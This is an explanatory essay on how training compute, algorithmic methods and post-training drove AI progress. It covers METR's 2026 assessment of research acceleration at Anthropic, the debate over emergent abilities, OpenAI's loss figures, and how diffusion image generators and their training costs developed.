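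These shares differ from the earlier estimate that growing compute accounts for nearly 60 percent of the doublings in effective compute, because they divide up the fall in perplexity between particular pairs of models, while the earlier estimate compares growth rates over nine years. Scale has the larger share in both. If Whitfill is right that the fit underestimates the effect of data, scale's share is probably higher still.

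A more serious problem is that the effects of scale and methods may not be separable. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may have allowed developers to use large amounts of compute productively, in which case some of the gains credited to scale are due to the transformer. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would have improved on a small LSTM by much less than GPT-3 improved on a small transformer. The gain from compute therefore depends on the architecture, so GPT-3's ability can't be divided into one share from compute and another from the transformer.

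### Compute or the calendar

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In their example, developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with exponentially growing compute but invent no new methods. The methods still seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as the models get larger. Compared with ordinary transformers, the models have a constant twofold advantage, so the measured improvement is zero.

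Gundlach and colleagues assumed that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the annual gain of 63 percent means that ten times the compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. At that rate, the jump in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would by itself have raised the advantage about sixfold in fifteen months.

Compute and algorithms therefore do not follow independent Moore's-law-like trends, so a forecaster cannot safely extend the two curves separately. Multiplying them to get effective compute still gives a valid total for a particular baseline. For a small developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

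A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in small tests, so a shortage of compute can delay its discovery as well as its benefits. This helps explain how the transformer, introduced in 2017, could contribute to a sudden change in 2022. It did not need to improve much in those five years, because each larger training run made it more valuable.

Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues found one clear change of pace, at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. But two large inventions are too few to establish a pattern, and the reconstruction covers only pre-training up to 2023.

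### Evidence from 2026 on whether progress is steady

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from inside an AI company that the pace could change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for about eleven weeks. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR records of training compute, test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

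METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

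If that is right, the contribution from methods must have more than doubled. For example, if compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and the total rate doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, methods would now be contributing three times as much. A forecast that assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress would have been wrong within a year.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet replace them. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same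 amount.

METR also gave reasons the doubling might be an overestimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot examine most of the best evidence because Anthropic removed it from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what drove the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

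Progress across the industry also sped up, but at a different time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline begins just before that acceleration, so Anthropic's doubling may have come on top of an earlier industry-wide speedup.

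In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

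A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is only five times GPT-4's estimated compute. If compute had kept growing 4 to 5 times a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, training runs would have reached 1 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the beginning of 2026, at least ten times the ceiling. Anthropic's models nevertheless led the field in 2026. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, not each model's exact compute, so nobody can calculate an annual rate of algorithmic progress from it.

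The newer gains also came from a different stage of training, post-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of models' pre-training losses with their scores on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It can greatly improve what a model does without changing its pre-training loss.

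The algorithmic progress of 2024 to 2026 is therefore partly a different quantity from the one that Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues measured, which was savings in the compute needed to predict text. OpenAI's published losses suggest that this kind of progress almost stopped for a time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the losses changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In those same years the growth of Epoch's index nearly doubled. The flat stretch might be partly an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and measured the loss on a small sample. But if the losses are even roughly right, prediction improved slowly while abilities improved quickly, so a steady rate for one would have been a bad guide to the other.

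The 2026 evidence limits how far Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion extends. Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute, so algorithmic progress does not simply follow the size of training runs. Compute may still matter at an earlier stage, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better methods. McCandlish described compute as an important foundation for AI research, though he argued that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expected progress to accelerate further as AI did more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much.

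## From lower prediction error to new abilities

Loss is an average over single tokens, but people judge a model by whether it finishes a whole task, such as a sum, a letter or a working program. Most tasks take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. A small improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase how often the whole task succeeds.

### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

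Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting every step right is p^L. For a 30-step task, raising p from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from 4 to 74 percent.

| Chance of getting one step right | Error per step, −ln p | Success over 5 steps | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 33% | 0.1% |
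| 90% | 0.105 | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 77% | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 95% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.5% | 97% |

Someone who tried the 90 percent model on the 30-step task would conclude that it could not do the task, but might use the 99 percent model every day. Real mistakes are not independent, since one error can cause others and a model sometimes corrects itself, but the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

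The arithmetic explains why early progress is hard to see, but it doesn't make the later rise fast. If the error per step is proportional to C^(−x), where C is training compute, then lengthening the task moves the success curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale of compute. The steepness depends only on x. Going from 4 to 74 percent on the 30-step task requires a tenfold cut in the error per step. If that error fell as slowly as the loss above the floor does in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the cut would require several million times the compute, or about ten years of growth at 4.5-fold a year. If an ability appears within a year or two, errors on that task must therefore fall much faster than errors on text in general.

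### Abilities that only the larger models had

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the small models' results.

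| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Following instructions after extra training | Google's FLAN, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Solving mathematics problems by writing out the steps | Google's LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
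| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Google's PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last row shows that people could badly misjudge what scale would do. When GPT-3 failed that test, its developers suggested that its design might be the cause and proposed a different one. PaLM later passed with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

These thresholds are rough because the models were far apart in size. The largest version of GPT-3 used 14 times as much training compute as the second largest, an increase that takes about 21 months at 4.5-fold growth a year. A gradual rise between the two would look like a jump on the graph.

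The thresholds also fell as methods improved. On 14 tests, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data. The threshold for instruction following fell most. At first, extra training to follow instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at about 68 billion. Within months, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, and OpenAI's InstructGPT work produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

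### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied to the original paper with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Two scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the option the model rates most likely is correct.

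Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic, using versions with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added questions, because a 100-question test cannot detect a success rate well below 1 percent. On the longer test, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring.

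"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produces jumps in measured ability on purpose. The researchers trained simple networks of increasing size to reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

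Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tests, the loss on the correct answers was improving in models that still scored at chance. But results on three tests that ask for written answers still jumped under every available score, including those that give partial credit, so they concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened that evidence by showing in simulations that two of the usual partial-credit scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, also change sharply when the error per token changes a little.

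Multiple-choice tests are better for settling the question, because the model doesn't have to get thirty things right in a row. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got almost the same scores, so loss predicted performance better than compute did.

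On eight of the 12 tests, including factual questions, reading comprehension and common sense, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions, and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. The threshold at 2.2 remained with both measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a 25 percent chance. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets 1.5, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming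 less overconfident, without knowing anything about the subject.

The same objection applies to one of Schaeffer and colleagues' own results. When they rescored four BIG-Bench tests with the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues suspect that the published graph divides each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on those tests, and the smaller ones again improved smoothly because they moved closer to guessing evenly among the options.

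| Test | Graded score | Does the jump remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-3 | Number of wrong tokens | No |
| Three BIG-Bench tests with written answers, LaMDA | BLEU and similar scores | Yes, but some of these scores are sharp themselves |
| Four BIG-Bench multiple-choice tests, LaMDA | Brier score | Disputed |
| Exam questions in English and Chinese, Du and colleagues' models | Probability of the right option, Brier score | Yes |
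| School mathematics, Du and colleagues' models | None tried | Unknown |

Models begin to improve on exam questions once their loss falls below a certain level, and then they improve gradually, so the remaining effect is better described as a starting point than a leap. The mathematics problems may be a case of multi-step arithmetic after all, since only the final answer counted. The tests without a threshold are also closer to what casual conversation requires, so fluent chat may have improved more gradually than exam performance.

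The dispute continues. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and others that attributes the apparent jumps to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes the abilities as inherently unpredictable, and in October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* described their suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were mirages. They also suggested that human judgement may have thresholds of its own, which matters more for products than for tests, but they knew of no study that had measured this. All-or-nothing scoring can be a poor way to measure a trend and still be a fair measure of usefulness, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with only four of its five digits right.

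### OpenAI's record of loss and ability

The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It links several levels of OpenAI's published losses to what the models could do.

| Loss | Model | Equally likely tokens | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
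| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | 2.2 or fewer | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | 2.0 | More transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The third column converts each loss to a perplexity. The differences in perplexity are small compared with the differences in ability. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 percent. At a loss of 0.76, this probability is 47 percent.

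Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. The admission carries weight because the post argues for making loss the industry's main measure of progress, and because OpenAI had tracked its models' losses for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made a stronger claim in a remark that thezvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

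It is also unclear how much of the ability comes from lower loss. As thezvi points out, almost everything about the models was improving over the same years, so a correlation with loss was to be expected. Du and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a causal link because they kept the training text and model design fixed, but they only support it for tests that pre-trained models can do directly.

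### Better models at almost the same loss

The link between prediction error and ability was weak in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the newer model outperformed industry professionals on GDPval, a test of professional work. According to thezvi, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in this period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model.

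A reasoning model can go back over the steps it writes out, which helps with long tasks even if the pre-trained model underneath gets no better at prediction. For example, a model that gets each step of a 30-step task right 90 percent of the time would complete the whole task about 4 percent of the time. If post-training taught it to catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would get 99 percent of steps right and complete the task about 74 percent of the time.

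A low loss may still have been necessary. In Pachocki's account, GPT-4 was the model that could use written-out reasoning productively, and OpenAI then developed that ability through further training. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its steps helped only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. On this view, pre-training determines which abilities later training can develop, sometimes years afterward. Someone forecasting from the loss alone would have expected very little progress from 2023 to 2025.

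### How far to trust the series

OpenAI measures the loss on its own computer code, so a model that had read more code would do better without conversing any better. The 0.99 that Pachocki associates with fluent conversation is therefore a measure of how well a model predicts code. The post gives no figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 for the same reason. Pachocki says GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could learn from a few examples, but that their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

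Part of the flat stretch could be due to OpenAI's change of tokens, if the company did not correct for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o and later models used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary can fit the same text into fewer tokens, but each token is then harder to predict. For example, if a model's errors on a passage add up to 91 over 100 tokens, its loss is 0.91. If the new vocabulary needs only 95 tokens for the passage and the total error stays the same, the loss is 0.96. That rise is more than half the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

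Two companies' prediction errors are comparable only when both use the same test and the same tokens. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft used the same test and tokens as OpenAI and reported a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies could instead report the error per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

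Another problem is that the loss cannot fall below some minimum. Pachocki expects each small reduction near that minimum to bring a larger gain in intelligence. If so, reductions of the same size would bring different gains in ability, and nobody knows how different because nobody knows what the minimum is.

### Why a forecast of loss gave no date

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, made the general objection in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The measure was how well models predict the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Branwen argued that nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character on that test indicates that a model will be useful, or that one at 0.90 will be mostly useless and one at 0.95 a toy. People who extended the trend line could say what it would cost to lower the score further, but not at which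 score a model would learn from a few examples, write software or support a profitable company.

Branwen also suggested that the average error may fall smoothly because it combines hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which a model learns fairly abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis by Michaud and others, who propose that predicting text consists of many discrete subtasks. Learning a single skill would barely change the average. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the error on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.0004, which is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

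Critics replied that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend on the Penn Treebank, and that forecasters could study how loss relates to particular tasks. They had a good example in a paper on a Google chatbot, where human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. This is evidence that conversation quality could be forecast from loss, at least within one family of models, but it did not show how high the rating had to be before millions of people would want to talk to a chatbot.

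Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 has the same gap. Even the date is uncertain, since going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since early 2026, but nearly three years at the earlier rate. When OpenAI gets there, it will still have to find out what the model can do, and Pachocki concedes that the company may not yet be testing for those abilities. In 2020, a forecaster who knew exactly how losses would fall could have worked out when a model would reach 0.99, but would have had no reason to single out that number.

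## How image generators became good enough for public use

Researchers could extend the loss curves of language models because the basic method stayed the same while the models grew. Image generation researchers changed their basic method several times between 2014 and 2021, and the generators of 2022 combined several of the resulting inventions. Whether compute determined when those generators appeared depends on what each invention added and how much computing the finished systems needed.

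### Generative adversarial networks

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator estimates which pictures in a mixture of real and generated ones are real. Training improves both in turn, so the generator has to produce better and better fakes. A trained generator makes a picture in a single pass, and by the late 2010s GANs could produce convincing portraits.

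GANs were weaker on variety. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe them as hard to train and mostly limited to image collections with little variety. A generator can fool its discriminator by making a few kinds of picture very well and ignoring the rest. That hardly matters for portraits, but it is a serious fault in a service where people can type any description.

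OpenAI's first DALL·E covered a much wider range of subjects by predicting each picture one token at a time. The computation this requires rises steeply with the number of tokens, so OpenAI had to compress each picture into 1,024 of them. Rombach and colleagues argue that such heavy compression limits image quality, and that milder compression would require too much computation.

### Making pictures by removing noise

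Sohl-Dickstein and others proposed diffusion in 2015. During training, a program takes a picture, adds random noise to it and has a network estimate the noise. The loss is the average, over many pictures and amounts of noise, of

|ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)|²

- ε is the noise that the program added.
- t is the step, from 1 (almost clean) to T (almost pure noise).
- x_t is the picture with the noise of step t.
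- ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise.

Each training example has a known right answer, which makes training much steadier than training two networks against each other. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes some of the estimated noise, and repeats. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail.

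Diffusion took five years to produce pictures that could compete with those of GANs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel achieved this in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by giving less weight in the loss to steps where the image is almost clean and the remaining noise affects only barely visible details. According to Rombach and colleagues, this weighting usually gives the best pictures. Changing the weights takes no extra compute, although Ho, Jain and Abbeel ran their experiments on chips that Google supplied through a research programme.

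Diffusion models still needed a lot of computing. Rombach and colleagues report that training the strongest ones took between 150 and 1,000 days on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. Making 50,000 pictures took about five days on a newer A100, or almost nine seconds each, because the network had to run between 25 and 1,000 times per picture.

### Steering with a caption

OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, linked words and pictures. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for captions, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them to produce similar lists when a picture and caption belonged together and dissimilar lists when they did not. The similarity between the lists therefore measures how well any caption fits any picture.

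Artists soon used CLIP to control image generators that had not been trained on captions. According to *Infinite Images and the latent camera*, starting in the spring of 2021, Ryan Murdock, Rivers Have Wings and others released free tools that combined CLIP with existing generators, including OpenAI's diffusion model. These tools repeatedly calculated which small changes to an unfinished picture would raise its CLIP score, then made those changes. The pictures were often strange, but anyone could now type a sentence and get an image.

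Later systems put the caption into the diffusion network itself and then exaggerated its effect, a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans describe it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). A single network learns to remove noise both with and without a caption, because the training program leaves out some of the captions, commonly 10 percent. When the network makes a picture, it estimates the noise twice at each step, and the program combines the estimates:

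guided estimate = U + w × (C − U)

- U is the estimate without the caption.
- C is the estimate with the caption.
- w is the strength of the guidance.

If the guidance strength w is 0, the caption has no effect, and if w is 1, the program uses the captioned estimate unchanged. If w is above 1, the program pushes the picture beyond that estimate and away from what the network would have drawn without a caption. For example, if the estimate for one point is 0.40 without the caption and 0.50 with it, a w of 4 gives 0.80. Stronger guidance makes pictures fit their captions better but vary less.

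Guidance doubles the computing needed to generate each picture but adds almost none to training, so it would not show up on a chart of training compute. The full paper dates from July 2022, but researchers were already using the method. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists OpenAI's GLIDE of 2021 among the systems that adopted it, along with DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. It also reports that the method produces much better pictures than the previous one, which used a separate image classifier to steer generation.

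### Working on a compressed picture

Rombach and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, reduced the computation that diffusion needs by running it on compressed versions of pictures, called latents, instead of on pixels. Most of the information in a digital picture describes details too fine to notice, yet a pixel-based network has to process all of it at every step. Before training the diffusion network, they trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress pictures and restore them almost perfectly.

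A 512-by-512-pixel image contains 786,432 numbers, counting red, green and blue separately. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces it to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point, or 16,384 in all, which is 48 times fewer. Developers can also train one autoencoder and reuse it for many diffusion models.

Stable Diffusion uses all of these ideas. It makes a picture as follows:

1. A text encoder, which is the caption half of a CLIP model, turns the caption into one list of numbers per token.
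2. The program fills a small grid with random numbers.
3. The diffusion network estimates the noise in the grid, once with the caption and once without.
4. The guidance formula combines the two estimates, and the program removes part of the noise.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, typically 50 times.
6. The autoencoder turns the finished grid into a full-sized picture.

The caption affects step 3 through cross-attention, a form of the attention calculation that transformers use. Each point in the grid is compared with every token of the caption, and the network mixes in information from the tokens in proportion to how relevant they are:

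softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

- Q comes from the points in the grid.
- K and V come from the caption's tokens.
- d is the length of the lists being compared.
- Softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

The token "dog" can receive a large weight where the shape of a dog is forming, and the next noise estimate moves that part of the picture closer to a dog.

DALL·E 2 and Imagen reached similar results with different methods. DALL·E 2 predicts the list of numbers that CLIP would give to a picture matching the caption, and a diffusion model draws a picture from that list. Imagen, which Google described in May 2022, processes the caption with T5, an ordinary language model, then uses one diffusion model to make a small picture and others to enlarge it. All three systems use diffusion and guidance, but they differ in how they process captions and in whether they compress the picture.

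### What Midjourney has disclosed

Nobody outside Midjourney knows for certain which of these methods its 2022 models used. In its August 2025 answer to a copyright lawsuit by Disney, Universal and other studios, Midjourney (2025) called its technology "a type of neural network designed to produce original images", which would describe a GAN as well as a diffusion model. The company said it had trained its models on billions of publicly available images paired with text, and admitted it had not made the specifics public. It also acknowledged that its chief executive, David Holz, had said version 6 was its third model trained from scratch. If Holz was right, some of the five earlier versions presumably built on existing models.

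Holz gave a little more detail in August 2022, in The Verge's *'An engine for the imagination'*. Midjourney had begun testing the technology in September 2021, a few months after the first CLIP tools appeared. Its training data came from "pretty much the internet". A recent update had made the pictures look much better, and Holz attributed this to data on which pictures users had liked, not to more paintings in the training set.

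The size of that training set is unclear. Holz mentioned "a hundred million images" to Forbes in 2022, as quoted in 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder on the Tool's Goal*. The court document's figure is in the billions, at least ten times as many. Both may be right, since the company kept training new versions.

Holz declined to say what Midjourney's own training cost but put a typical run for an image model at about $50,000, with three to twenty attempts before one worked. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO* reported the figure without distinguishing it from Midjourney's own costs, but it should not be taken as a disclosure of them.

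More about Midjourney's models may come out in court. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), an order of 29 September 2026 requires the company to give the studios' lawyers and experts, but not the public, all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8, including captions. Version 4 came out in November 2022, so the order does not cover the models that made Midjourney famous that summer.

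### Training compute for image models

Stable Diffusion is the best documented case. Replicate's *stable diffusion*, a copy of the model's official description, lists 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* reports that the first version, which used part of that time, trained for 237,000 steps on small pictures and then 194,000 on larger ones. Replicate lists 2,048 pictures per step, which makes about 880 million pictures, counting repeats.

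Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an estimate of how fast the chips actually ran. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports both the FLOP and the A100 time for its own diffusion model, which works out at about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, Stable Diffusion's 150,000 A100-hours come to 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. At a third of the A100's peak 16-bit speed, in line with the rule Amodei and Hernandez used, they come to 5.6 × 10²². Stable Diffusion therefore used between an eighth and a fifth of GPT-3's compute, although it came out two years later. Google's PaLM, a language model from April 2022, used 45 to 60 times as much as Stable Diffusion.

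Sehwag and colleagues also collected training times for other systems. The table converts them at the same speed.

| Model | A100-hours | Training compute | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 1,000,000 | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 200,000 | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP | 18% |
| Imagen | 171,000 | 4.7 × 10²² FLOP | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150,000 | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP | 13% |

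DALL·E 2 is the exception, but its figure of one million hours is so round that it looks like a rough estimate. Imagen's figure is also uncertain, because Google used its own chips and someone had to convert the hours. Even if the DALL·E 2 figure is right, PaLM, which came out the same month, used about nine times as much compute.

### Was such a run affordable earlier?

Stable Diffusion's training reportedly cost $600,000. If price-performance doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, the same run would have cost between $2.4 million and $3.4 million in 2017. These figures may be too low, because newer chips gained extra speed on 16-bit numbers. At the fastest rate for Nvidia's chips, a doubling every 1.44 years, the run would have cost $6.7 million, ignoring the rise in chip prices. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million on GPT-3 in 2020, so a large company could have afforded the run in 2017 or soon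 afterwards.

The necessary hardware also existed by 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used about five times as much compute as Stable Diffusion later did. Total compute is a less reliable guide to whether GPT-3 could have been trained then, because developers had to split that model across many chips. Stable Diffusion has only 0.86 billion parameters and fits on a single chip, so each chip can process its own pictures and exchange only the corrections to the model.

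New methods, not compute, determined when Stable Diffusion became possible. In 2017 nobody had a good diffusion method, CLIP, classifier-free guidance or latent diffusion. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in December 2021, and Stable Diffusion was released to the public eight months later. If the field had been short of compute instead of ideas, latent diffusion would not have become a product so quickly.

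However, methods other than diffusion could also make good pictures if developers spent enough. Google's Parti, a 2022 system, predicts pictures token by token, as the first DALL·E did. Its version with 20 billion parameters matched Imagen's score on the usual quality measure, though a version with 0.75 billion did clearly worse. GigaGAN, a 2023 GAN, scored better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about three-quarters of the training time. The new diffusion methods mattered most because they brought the cost within reach of small companies such as Midjourney, which had only about ten employees.

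Cheaper chips probably also helped researchers run the experiments that led to the new methods, and helped companies serve customers. Rombach and colleagues used a single A100 for each comparison in one set, which would have been much slower on older chips. Holz told The Verge that every image came from a $20,000 server that Midjourney rented by the minute, and The Decoder reported that the company used about 10,000 servers. Buying them would have cost around $200 million, hundreds of times the price of training Stable Diffusion. The trend in price-performance affected a popular image service's running costs much more than its training costs.

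### How far the cost has fallen

Any measurement of falling cost needs a fixed level of quality. The usual choice is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A network trained to classify photographs turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two sets is

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

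- m₁ and m₂ are the average lists for the real and generated pictures.
- S₁ and S₂ are tables of how the numbers in the lists vary together.
- tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal.

Lower scores are better, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that real images would score 0. The scores below use 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. GenEval is a separate test of whether a picture shows the right objects in the right colours and positions, and higher scores are better.

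| Model | Year | A100-hours | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 150,000 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | 18,100 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT | 2024 | 1,270 | 12.66 | 0.46 |

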